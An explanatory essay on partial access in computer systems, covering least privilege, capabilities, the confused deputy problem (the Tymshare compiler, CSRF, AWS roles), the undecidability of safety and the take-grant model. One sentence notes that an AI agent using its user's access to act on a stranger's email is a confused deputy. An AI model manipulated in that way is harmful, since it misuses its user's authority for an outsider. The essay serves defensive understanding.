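# Partial access to computer systems: why it is hard to grant and how it becomes total

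## What partial access means and how systems enforce it

Partial access to a computer system allows some actions on the system and no others. Companies and operating systems routinely grant it to employees, programs and now AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions. The recipient, or grantee, very often ends up with more access than its job requires, even when the job is as small as running a card game.

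*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses Solitaire as its example. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and write the score to one file that the player picks. On the widely used systems of the time, including Windows, Macintosh and the Unix family, the game could do everything its user could do. It could delete any file the user could delete, search the user's email for information to sell, or install a back door and send spam. Solitaire presumably does none of this, but an attacker who took control of it through a bug would gain all of that access. If the game had only its window and its score file, the attacker could at worst make it stop working or record a false score. Phone apps now usually run in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. A program that someone starts from a Unix command line still gets all of that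 person's access by default.

Solitaire's permissions are the actions that the system's rules directly allow it to take, such as writing to the score file. Its authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs and people that act on its requests. If a backup program copies the score file to a company server every night, the game has the authority to put data on that server, although it has no permissions there. Escalation is using granted access to obtain access that nobody granted. A Solitaire with access only to its score file would escalate if it wrote something there that caused a more powerful program to delete the user's photographs. The ordinary Solitaire can delete them directly, without escalating.

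When a program asks Unix to open a file, it presents no credential. The system checks whose account the program runs under and allows or refuses the request on that basis. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority and compares it to a building where the doors have no keys and open for the right people. A program with ambient authority never selects which of its rights to use for a given request. This becomes dangerous when the program serves several parties, because one of them may lead it to use authority it holds from another. Such a program is called a "confused deputy".

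### Least privilege and two companion principles

The usual wording of the rule that Solitaire breaks comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey of how computers of the day kept users out of one another's data. Many widely used commercial systems did not try to do this. On most early time-sharing services, where many people used one machine at once, a user's files were either private or open to everybody. The first part of the survey, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, and three of them matter most for partial access.

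Least privilege requires each program and each user to operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation into a misused privilege, since fewer programs had that privilege.

Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Reusing the result of an earlier check saves time but is risky, because the rules may have changed since. When the system revokes a user's access to a file they are using, letting them finish may leak sensitive data, but cutting them off at once may ruin legitimate work.

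Least common mechanism means minimizing the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on. Any shared mechanism may carry information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy all of them. If a function could go in either the supervisor (the privileged program that runs the machine, roughly today's kernel) or a library that each user can replace, Saltzer and Schroeder advised putting it in the library.

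Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts least privilege among the staples of security practice and complete mediation among the ideas that "failed to thrive". University courses still teach both principles. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization*, a course page from 2026, attributes almost every escalation attack to a grantee that had too much privilege. That may well be right, but excess privilege is much easier to identify after an attack than before one.

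### The access matrix, lists and capabilities

To grant some access and withhold the rest, a system needs a record of who may do what. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described that record as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a party that can have access, each column for a thing to protect, and each cell holds the actions that the party may take on the thing. Miller, Yee and Shapiro give a small example, with three users and three files on a Unix machine:

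| | Account list | Personal file | Login notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | read | write | none |
| **Bob** | read | none | read |
| **Carol** | read | write | read |

On a real machine most of the cells would be empty, so Lampson thought it impractical to store the whole table. A system can instead store each column with its file. The column for the personal file then contains "Alice: write; Carol: write", and is called an access control list. Alternatively, a system can store each row with its user. Alice's row contains "read the account list; write the personal file", and is called a capability list. Each entry is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it.

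The two arrangements call for different kinds of guard. Saltzer and Schroeder liken the guard with an access control list to a shop clerk who checks a customer against a list of people with credit. The clerk has to know who is asking. A capability works more like the key to a lock, and the lock opens for whoever holds the key. Checking a key is quicker than searching a list, but the guard has no idea how the holder came by it, so it is harder to say afterwards which person was accountable. Most systems of the time combined the two. They consulted a list when a user first asked for something and then issued a temporary ticket for the many small accesses that followed. (Whether lists and capabilities are otherwise equivalent is a matter of long dispute.)

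The table also changes as people work. Under Lampson's rules, the owner of a file can add any permission on that file to anyone's row. A party that holds a permission but does not own the file can pass the permission on if the entry carries a mark called the copy flag. Lampson introduced the flag because, without it, nobody could stop an untested program from giving away the access its user had lent it. He noted that a party still cannot prevent a program under its control from cooperating with an outsider, and gave cheating on a test as an example.

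### Why permission and authority come apart

Bob's cell for the personal file is empty, but he may still be able to change that file. Suppose Carol runs a program that accepts text from other users and writes it into the file. If Bob sends the program a paragraph, his paragraph goes into the file without anyone breaking a rule or changing a cell in the table. Bob therefore has the authority to add text through Carol's program, even though he has no permission on the file.

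Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrate the distinction with an example in which Alice may read a file, Bob may not, and Alice sends Bob copies. They adapted it from earlier work by Bishop and Snyder, who separated *de jure* transfers of access, which change the table, from *de facto* transfers, which do not. Bob's authority depends on both the table and what the programs between him and the file do. He can change only a date if that is all Carol's program accepts, but he can do nearly as much as Carol if it accepts anything.

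The access matrix alone therefore isn't enough to determine a grantee's authority. One can still use it to calculate an outer limit by assuming that every program along the way will pass on whatever it can. Miller and Shapiro point out that this calculation gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". For Bob and the personal file it gives "maybe", even if someone wrote Carol's program specifically to limit him to dates. A tighter answer requires examining the program's behaviour, and its reliability depends on the quality of that examination.

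This leaves the field's best-known principle ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the "least privilege" of 1975 should mean least permission or least authority. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their emphasis was on direct access to information, which favours permission, but they conceded in the same passage that there seemed to be no conceptual reason to treat indirect access differently. Their purpose in stating the principle favours authority, because an error can do damage through intermediate programs as easily as it can directly. Bob's access to the personal file is already as small as it can be if privilege means permission, but if it means authority, somebody needs to examine Carol's program.

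### What a grantor has to get right

Anyone who grants partial access has to know what the job needs, what the grant reaches and whether the enforcement holds.

The access a program needs is hard to state in advance, even for Solitaire. Nobody knows which file the game must write to until the player picks one, so a policy fixed before the game starts will either cover far too many files or miss the right one. Denying the game all file access is safe, but then it cannot save a score. If the system prompts the player to approve each new access, it produces what Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro call a "torrent of annoying security dialog boxes".

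The least privilege needed for a job also depends on how the program that does it was written. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro compare two Unix programs, cp and cat, either of which can copy one file into another. A user who runs cp gives it two file names as text. The program has to open those files itself, and since the user might type any name, it needs access to every file the user has. With cat, the user's command shell can open the two files first and pass them over already open, so cat needs only the right to read one and write the other. In practice, Unix gives both programs all of the user's access anyway.

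Their remedy is to treat the user's choice of a file as permission for the program to use it. When the player selects a score file in a dialog box, that selection can give the game access to that file and no other. Polaris, an experimental system from HP Labs, did this for existing Windows programs by running each one in an account with almost no access and adding a file when the user opened it. This approach works for Solitaire and spreadsheets. It helps less with an email program, which Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro considered the worst case among the programs that ordinary people run, because even the access it legitimately needs is a combination that can do a great deal of harm.

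Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the question of what a grant reaches by asking whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could get access to a file X. Answering it requires checking not only O'Hara's cell for X in the table, but also whether O'Hara can change who has access to X, whether O'Hara can change who is able to make that change, and so on up. O'Hara could also reach X through a program like Carol's, which acts for O'Hara without changing the table.

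A system ultimately enforces limits on access through hardware or software that refuses forbidden requests. In the simplest design that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the processor holds two numbers, the start of the running program's area of memory and its length. On every memory access, the hardware compares the address with these numbers and blocks anything outside the area. To stop the program from loading new numbers itself, the processor accepts them only when a particular bit is on, and that bit is on only while the supervisor is running. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point. The same hardware keeps users apart and protects the supervisor from all of them. However, it can't detect whether the supervisor has loaded the wrong numbers, and will enforce whatever limits they set.

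The supervisor and that hardware belong to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system whose failure breaks every limit. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it to include all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. *Trusted computing base (TCB)* in ATIS's telecommunications glossary adds that someone must also have entered the policy's settings correctly, since even a flawless kernel will let the wrong people in if its access matrix is wrong.

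"Trusted" is slightly misleading here because it refers to dependence, not confidence. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro define the base as whatever everything else in the system is necessarily vulnerable to. In an ordinary company, they include the kernel, the administrators' accounts and the administrators themselves. They apply the same idea to a single user. If every program she runs has all of her access, any of them can destroy everything she has, so all of them, including Solitaire, are part of the base her files depend on. Limiting the programs' access removes them from that base, but whatever enforces the limits remains in it.

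Saltzer and Schroeder reported in 1975 that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to obtain information they had no right to. Ordinary use had not exposed the flaws, because people doing their work do not look for improper ways in. They advised keeping the protection machinery small enough to inspect line by line.

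## The Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file

Around 1977, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing information because a user gave a compiler an unexpected file name. Hardy (1988) calls his account in *The Confused Deputy* "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

The compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was in a system directory called SYSX. Any user could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to a SYSX file whose name they had built into the compiler. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory.

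The billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The user therefore had the authority to destroy the billing file through the compiler, despite having no permission to write to it.

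### Repairs that failed

Hardy first considers having the compiler check the names it receives. It could refuse to write in other directories, but people had good reasons to send their output there. It could refuse only names in SYSX, but the debugging code was written before anyone had thought of the name "SYSX", and someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. Refusing just the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler for each new sensitive file.

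The debugging code was correct when its author wrote it. In Hardy's view, it became wrong when Tymshare added the home files licence, which changed what the compiler's requests could do but not the code itself. To notice this, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it wasn't clear what to do about it.

The operating system's rules for opening files were also getting more complicated. Each new clause that allowed access created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

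The licence violated least privilege, since the compiler needed to write only one file in SYSX but could write them all. A licence for the statistics file alone would have saved the billing records. But a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming that file as the destination for debugging output, because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy warns anyone looking for a different solution to remember that the statistics file needs protection too. He leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists don't solve the problem. They fail for the statistics file because its list has to include the compiler, which will write debugging output there for any user who names the file.

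Tymshare tried a more general repair, a system call (a request to the operating system) that let the compiler "switch hats". Before opening a file, the compiler could choose whether to use its own licence or the access of the user who had run it. If it chose the user's access for debugging output, an attempt to open the billing file would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and Hardy found no obvious way to extend the call to kinds of access other than file access.

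### Two masters

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having access from two sources. It had all the access of the user who ran it, as well as the licence Tymshare had given it. It needed the licence for statistics and the user's access for debugging output, but it could not specify which one it was using when it asked to open a file. The operating system allowed a request if either was sufficient.

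The compiler also got the file's name from the user but its permission to write to that file from the licence. *ACLs don't*, a later paper on access control lists, argues more generally that such lists can't give correct answers when more than two parties are involved, because information needed for the decision is lost as a request passes from one party to the next. When Tymshare's operating system received the name of the billing file, it had no record that the user had chosen it.

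### Handing over the file instead of its name

Hardy proposes replacing both file names with capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file when installing the compiler, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. The compiler would use Tymshare's capability to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output, without needing to know either file's name.

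To overwrite the billing file, a user would now need a capability for it, and anyone who had one could do so without the compiler. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, but a user cannot make it write debugging output there by typing the file's name. Someone with legitimate access to another file in SYSX can still send output to that file, which a check on directory names would have blocked.

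| Where the user asks for debugging output | Licence for all of SYSX | Licence for the statistics file only | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The user's own file** | works | works | works |
| **The billing file** | overwrites billing records | refused | user has no capability to hand over |
| **The statistics file** | overwrites statistics | overwrites statistics | user has no capability to hand over |
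| **A file in SYSX that the user may write** | works | works | works |

The Unix commands cp and cat differ in the same way: cp receives file names, while cat receives files that the user's shell has already opened. Suppose both commands had a licence like the compiler's and a user tried to copy junk over the billing file. cp would open the file under its licence and overwrite it. With cat, the shell would try to open the file using the user's own access, and the operating system would refuse, so cat would never receive the file.

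Unix refers to an open file by a number called a file descriptor. In lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program with limited access carries out Hardy's remedy by opening the debugging file and passing its descriptor to the compiler. A program can't gain access to a new file by guessing a number, because it has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from another program. Unix therefore has something close to a capability, alongside permissions that depend on the user's account. Miller and colleagues find it ironic that people describe only the account-based permissions as access control.

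Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage. He reports that systems built on them were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and by 1988 he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, was based on capabilities. His account of the failed repairs doesn't depend on the claim about size, and anyone can check that account by working through the table.

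### A browser with someone else's form

A web browser also takes instructions from two sources, as Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* points out. One is its user, whose logins it holds, and the other is the pages of every site the user visits. When someone logs in to a bank, the bank's site typically gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to that site. A malicious page that the person visits afterward can contain a form that asks the bank to transfer money. The browser submits the form and may attach the bank's cookie. If it does, the bank receives a request that appears to come from its customer, even though the attacker never sees the cookie. This attack is called cross-site request forgery.

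IETF's *Cookies* (2026), a draft of the technical standard for cookies, describes the cause in nearly the same terms as Hardy. The web address identifies what the request should act on and the cookie authorizes the request, so an attacker can choose the address while the browser supplies the cookie.

The classic defence is to put a large random value, an anti-forgery token, in each of the site's own forms and reject any submission without the right value. The malicious page can't include the token because it has no access to the value. The form then carries its own authorization, much as a capability would. Valsorda (2025), in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, identifies two drawbacks: developers have to add the token to every form, and an attacker who reads a token from the site's pages can forge requests again.

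Newer browsers offer a different defence, a header called Sec-Fetch-Site that shows the server whether a request came from the same site, from a different site or directly from the user. Valsorda recommends that servers use it to reject any request from elsewhere that would change something. All major browsers have supported the header since 2023, and version 1.25 of the programming language Go includes a protection based on it. Willison writes that Datasette, a tool for publishing data, replaced its tokens with this check in 2026.

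The header is closer to Tymshare's hats than to a capability. It leaves the address and the cookie separate, and adds information about who made the request. It probably works better than the hats did because a web server usually only needs to distinguish its own pages from everyone else's. But some services that let people use one login on several sites depend on requests from other sites, so Valsorda wants a narrow way to bypass the check.

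A token in a form also doesn't stop clickjacking, in which a malicious page displays the bank's real page invisibly on top of a game. The user tries to click on the game but presses the bank's button. The form is genuine, so its token is correct. Waterken's proposal is to put an unguessable secret in the page's address, so the attacker can't load the page. The IETF draft also suggests treating web addresses as capabilities, but warns that this is "not a panacea".

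### A cloud service with many customers

*The confused deputy problem*, a page in Amazon Web Services' documentation, gives an example with a fictional company, Example Corp, which monitors cloud spending for many customers. A customer creates a role, a set of permissions in the customer's account that Example Corp can use temporarily, and gives Example Corp the role's identifier. The identifier is not secret, so another customer could learn or guess it and give it to Example Corp as their own. Example Corp then uses the role, as it is authorized to do, and may show the first customer's data to the second.

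The standard defence is an "external ID". Example Corp generates a different ID for each customer, however many it has, and includes it whenever it asks to use a role on that customer's behalf. Suppose the first customer's ID is 12345 and the second's is 67890. The first customer sets its role to accept only requests that include 12345. If the second customer submits the first customer's role, Example Corp sends 67890 and Amazon refuses the request.

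The protection depends on Example Corp choosing the external IDs. If customers can edit their own, the second customer can enter 12345. In *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, the security firm Praetorian reports an older test of 90 companies that offered services of this kind. It found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% had web pages that appeared to prevent changes to the ID, but their servers accepted an altered one. AWS also tells vendors to test each role without the correct ID and not to store the role if it still works, which catches customers who forgot to require the ID.

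Praetorian argues that the problem starts with letting a customer grant access by supplying an identifier that isn't secret. At the time of its test, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had customers hand over a key instead. A customer who doesn't have someone else's key can't submit it, so the key does what Hardy's capability did for the billing file. But the vendor has to store all those keys safely, and Amazon recommends roles partly to avoid this. Praetorian claims only that the case for roles is weaker than vendors usually suggest, not that keys are always better.

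Amazon's own services can also become confused deputies. If a company lets Amazon's logging service write to its storage without further conditions, a stranger who knows the storage area's name can tell the service to send the stranger's logs there. Nearly the same thing happened at Tymshare. Amazon's remedy is for the company to accept logs only when the service is acting for an account the company has listed.

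### Misusing the right capability

Even with Hardy's remedy in place, a user can affect the statistics file without naming it. Someone who compiles thousands of programs full of one obscure feature will make that feature look popular, even though the compiler will have used the capability Tymshare gave it as intended.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk examine this problem in a small programming language built for the purpose. They count a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every resource the attacker wants to change, the attacker's actions make no difference to its final contents or the attacker could have written the same contents directly. They prove that their version of capabilities stops attacks in which the attacker supplies the reference to the target, as the Tymshare user did. It does not stop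 attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. For example, a web server that is allowed to update a database may write an attacker's text into it. An AI agent that uses its user's access to act on a stranger's email has the same problem.

Capabilities would prevent every such attack if the deputy held no references to anything the attacker wanted to change and couldn't change directly. But most deputies exist to hold such references, and Rajani and colleagues concede that the restriction makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

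Their alternative is to track where data came from. Each value carries a label for the least trusted source that influenced it, and the system refuses to write a value with a low label to a more trusted resource. To catch every attack, it also has to track indirect influence, such as an attacker's input deciding which of two fixed values the program writes. This takes more work while the program runs and stops some harmless programs. It also needs exceptions, because a compiler that charges by the size of the source code has to let users influence their bills. The programmer must mark the billing code as an exception, and the guarantee doesn't cover that code.

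Capability researchers disagree about how much of this to call a confused deputy problem. In the mailing-list discussion *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) gives an example. Alice keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet and puts a word in every file whose letter it contains. Bob's service tells her which files to update. A malicious Bob can name an unrelated file, and Alice will use her own access to overwrite it. Karp's solution is to give Bob capabilities for only the word files and let him designate a file only by returning its capability. Mike Stay replied that Bob could still have Alice put "dog" in the file for Z, unless she also checked that the word belonged there. Karp answered that he was asking whether Bob could make Alice write to a file she did not want written, and that the correctness of Bob's answers was a different issue. Capabilities solve the problem as Karp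 defines it, but under Stay's definition Alice must also write her own check.

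## The 1976 proof that the reach of a grant cannot always be computed

Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether O'Hara could ever get access to file X. To answer that, a program would start from the access matrix, work through everything that O'Hara and the other users could do under the system's rules, and report whether any of it gives O'Hara access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no program can do this for every set of rules. A few months later Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, presented a set of rules for which a program can do it quickly.

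### Commands that change the matrix

Harrison and colleagues start from Lampson's matrix. They call the users and running programs in its rows "subjects" and the files and other things in its columns "objects". Subjects are also objects, so one subject can have access to another. The paper's "rights" are permissions such as read and write, as well as ownership.

Only commands change the matrix, and each system has a fixed list of them. A command first tests whether particular rights are present in particular cells. If they all are, it carries out a sequence of operations. The six kinds of operation are entering a right into a cell, deleting a right from a cell, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. A command has no loops or branches, and it can't test whether a right is absent. Harrison and colleagues kept commands this simple to model protection without including general-purpose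 computation.

Three kinds of command are enough for ordinary file sharing. The first creates a file and enters "own" in the creator's cell for it. The second lets the owner enter read, write or execute in anyone's cell for that file, and the third lets the owner delete those entries. To create two files, Code and Data, and let Joe execute Code and read Data, Sam runs four commands. The model does not specify who runs which command next, because real users are unpredictable.

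Unix was harder to fit into the model because no command can give a right to every user when the number of users is unlimited. Harrison and colleagues instead treated each file as a subject and recorded "anyone can read" in the matrix cell where that file's row and column meet.

Harrison and colleagues call a matrix unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could enter that right in a cell that did not already contain it. Such a "leak" may be harmless, like Sam's leak of the right to read when he let Joe read Data. One should therefore remove Sam from the matrix, along with anyone else who could give the right away but is trusted not to, and then check whether the remaining subjects can spread it. Harrison and colleagues thought that a user should at least be able to find this out before granting a right.

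Sometimes it is easy to tell whether anyone can gain a right. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give an example in which Alice owns a file, and the only command that can grant the right to read must be run by someone who already has that right. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody, including Alice, can ever get it. But ownership leaks as soon as anyone creates a file.

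### A Turing machine in the matrix

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape, divided into cells that each hold one symbol. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell. A fixed table of rules then determines, from that symbol and the machine's current state, what it writes in the cell, whether it moves one cell left or right, and its next state. The machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an algorithm for deciding safety in every system could be used to determine this, so no such algorithm can exist.

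They represented each tape cell by a subject. Each subject owns the next one along, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a tape cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's state becomes another such right, which belongs to whichever subject represents the cell the machine is reading. The last subject also holds a right called "end". If the tape begins 1, 0, 1, 1 and the machine is in state q and reading the second cell, the matrix looks like this:

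| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 1 | own | | |
| **s2** | | 0, q | own | |
| **s3** | | | 1 | own |
| **s4** | | | | 1, end |

Suppose one of the machine's rules is that in state q, on reading 0, it writes 1, moves left and enters state p. The corresponding command takes two subjects. It checks that the first owns the second and that the second holds both q and 0 over itself. It then replaces q and 0 with 1 and gives the first subject p over itself. In the matrix above, this command can run only on s1 and s2. Afterwards s2 holds 1, and s1 holds 1 and p.

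A move to the right works the same way until the machine reaches the subject with "end". A separate command then creates a new subject, makes the previous last subject its owner, gives it a blank symbol and the machine's new state, and moves "end" to it. Only one subject holds a state at any time, so at most one command can run, and the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine enters that state.

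Writing a separate algorithm for each system would not always work either. Some Turing machines can run any other machine's program from their own tape. Encoding such a machine produces a single fixed list of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety from every starting matrix.

A program can still try sequences of commands one after another. If a leak is possible, it will eventually find one, but otherwise it may run forever. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes search methods that work this way, using heuristics to look for a sequence that enters a chosen right. Such a search can reliably confirm that a leak is possible but often can't rule one out. The outer limit that Miller and Shapiro described has the opposite weakness, since it can rule out a leak but can't confirm that one is possible.

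It may still be possible to prove things about a particular system. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to deciding whether a grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but most programming languages have grammars that people can prove unambiguous, because those grammars belong to a family for which a test exists. Operating system designers can likewise choose rules they can analyse, as the developers of the seL4 kernel later did.

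*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) cites a textbook by the security researcher Matt Bishop for the point that the 1976 construction was deliberately artificial and its assumptions impractical for real systems. That is fair, since people do not share files by granting rights that stand for symbols on a tape. But the individual commands are ordinary. They test a few cells, create a subject and enter some rights, as also happens when a user starts a new program. Harrison and colleagues left open which features of a system make the reach of a grant impossible to compute in general.

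### The cost of deciding easier cases

Safety becomes decidable if each command can carry out only one operation. Creating a file and recording its owner takes two, so in such a system a new object arrives with nothing in its row or column, and no command can distinguish it from another new object. For the purpose of leaking a right, one new subject is as good as a thousand. This puts a limit on how long a search has to go on. With *g* rights, *s* subjects and *o* objects at the start, if a leak is possible at all, some command can cause it after at most

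*g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1

earlier commands. For three users, three files and three rights, the limit is 3 × 4 × 7 + 1 = 85, because the users count as objects too.

Trying every sequence of up to 85 commands would take far too long, but Harrison and colleagues point to a better method whose running time, for any fixed list of commands, is polynomial in the size of the matrix. If the list is part of the input rather than fixed, the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from commands with many conditions. For example, the matrix could record who knows whom among a thousand people, and a command could enter a right only when given twenty people who all know one another. Finding out whether the command can ever run requires finding such a group or showing that none exists, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

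Another restriction is to forbid commands from creating anything. The matrix then can't grow, so it has only finitely many possible contents, and a program could decide the question by checking them all. This case matters because every real machine has a limit on how many objects it can hold. But three users, three files and three rights already allow 2⁵⁴ different matrices, or about 18 quadrillion. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. It probably takes exponential time, which makes it impractical to solve even though it is decidable.

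The 1976 paper says its positive result is of no use unless someone can strengthen it. The paper's own file-sharing example already breaks the one-operation rule.

Tripunitara and Li later found that its proof also contained an error, which several textbooks had copied. The proof ignored commands that delete rights, on the assumption that deletion can't help to cause a leak. That assumption is wrong if a leak means entering a right where it was absent just before the command ran. For example, if Joe loses the right to read a file and then regains it, this is a leak that could not have happened without the deletion. Tripunitara and Li think that Harrison and colleagues probably meant entering a right that was absent from the starting matrix. Under that definition, Joe's regained right is not a leak and the proof works. Tripunitara and Li also repaired the proof for the other definition and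 showed that the general question is undecidable under both. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), which studies the same kind of question in a more modern access-control model, cites these differences as evidence of how subtle safety analysis is.

### The take-grant model

Jones and colleagues chose a small set of rules and worked out what a program could compute about them. They remark that people had broken into supposedly secure systems within hours, and that simple-looking protection mechanisms can interact in very complex ways.

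Their model is a graph. An arrow from x to y with the label "read" means that x may read y. Two further rights, take and grant, control how access spreads. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out the four rules, which only subjects can use:

- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds over something else.
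- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds over something else.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up any of its rights over y.

Suppose that x is a manager's program, y is an assistant's program and z is a salary file. The manager's program may take rights from the assistant's and may read the salary file. The assistant's program has no rights over either. Access seems to flow only towards the manager, since x can help itself to whatever y holds and y can take nothing from x. But if both cooperate, y can obtain the right to read z in four steps, using a derivation that UC Davis (2026) teaches in its computer security course:

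| Step | What happens | New arrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | | x may take from y; x may read z |
| **1** | y creates a new object, v | y may take from v and grant to v |
| **2** | x takes from y the right to grant to v | x may grant to v |
| **3** | x grants v the right to read z | v may read z |
| **4** | y takes from v the right to read z | y may read z |

Step 2 is legal because x may take any right y holds, which since step 1 includes the right to grant to v. Step 3 is legal because x now has that right and could already read z. Step 4 uses the take right that y gave itself when it created v. The new object v serves as a drop box, which the assistant's program creates. The manager's program puts the right to read z in it, and the assistant's program takes that right out.

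The assistant's program can't do this alone, because x carries out steps 2 and 3. But the manager doesn't have to intend it, since a bug or a misleading request can make x carry out those steps.

A similar derivation works if y may grant to x instead. Bishop concludes that neither the direction of the arrow between two subjects nor the choice between take and grant affects what they can share. Subjects connected by such arrows form an "island", and a right that one member holds is available to all of them.

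Objects need more careful analysis because they can't act. If x and y can both take from a folder but neither can grant to it, they can't use it to exchange rights. If x can grant to the folder and y can take from it, x can pass rights to y through it. Rights can also travel from y to x, although Bishop needs five steps for that direction.

A program can decide whether someone can ever obtain a right by looking for a holder of the right and a chain of islands and usable objects that leads from the holder to that person. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gave the exact conditions. A program can test them in linear time, so doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the work. Searches for escalation paths in cloud accounts similarly follow chains of permissions.

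This speed is surprising, because subjects can create as many new nodes as they like, and unlimited creation supplied the endless tape in the 1976 proof. An explanation comes from a proof in Bishop and Snyder (1979), *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. New nodes connect to the original graph only through the subject that created them or their ancestors. That subject can stand in for them in the analysis, so creation never links two parts of the graph that were not already linked. This explanation is better than Bishop's, which attributes the speed to each rule carrying out one operation, as in the decidable systems of Harrison and colleagues. That can't be quite right, since the create rule both makes a node and gives its creator rights over it.

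The rules are also cruder than those of many real systems. The model has no equivalent of Lampson's copy flag, so a subject can pass on anything it holds to anyone it may grant to. It also assumes that everyone cooperates perfectly, which Bishop and Snyder call prudent but perhaps not very realistic. They point to two refinements from Snyder's work on theft and conspiracy in the model. One assumes that everyone except the owners of the information will help. The other counts how many conspirators a transfer needs, since a larger group is harder to recruit. In his thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, Bishop added three extensions to the model and used it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system. He concluded that the extended model could find security flaws in real systems.

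### Data that moves without a permission

The take-grant rules track permissions, so they don't cover data that people pass on as copies. In an example from Bishop and Snyder, Baker and Charlie share a mailbox file, and Charlie also has a private file. Abel has no access to the mailbox but can take rights from Baker, and so takes the right to read it. Charlie then copies his private file into the mailbox, believing that only Baker will see it, and Abel reads the copy.

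No sequence of takes and grants could have given Abel the right to read Charlie's private file, because no take or grant arrow leads to or from Charlie. A copy of the file is less useful than the right to read it, since the copy may be incomplete and won't reflect later changes, but Abel still learns what Charlie wrote.

Harrison and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They modelled reading through another subject as a command that enters the right to read and then immediately deletes it. The right's brief appearance in the matrix marks the point at which data could move. Bishop and Snyder instead added four rules to take-grant, each of which draws a dashed arrow to show that x may learn what z contains:

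| Rule | Situation | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Post** | z writes to y and x reads y | x and z |
| **Pass** | y reads z and writes to x | y |
| **Spy** | y reads z and x reads y | x and y |
| **Find** | z writes to y and y writes to x | y and z |

Abel's use of the mailbox is an example of post. A rule can use a dashed arrow that another rule has added. Data can't get past two neighbouring objects, such as two files, because neither can copy anything to the other. Dashed arrows are not permissions, so a subject can't take or grant them. Bishop and Snyder proved that a program can still decide in linear time whether any combination of the old and new rules could move data from one place to another. They offer the four rules as a representative sample, and a real system may allow other transfers or only some of these.

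Swapping read and write in the rules shows whose data could end up in a file, which matters more for the Tymshare compiler. The user could send input to the compiler and the compiler could write to the billing file, so the swapped rules add a dashed arrow from the user to the billing file. That arrow would have been a correct warning, but the rules would also add it if the compiler had the same licence and its code only ever wrote statistics. Like the access matrix, the graph leaves out how a program responds to requests.

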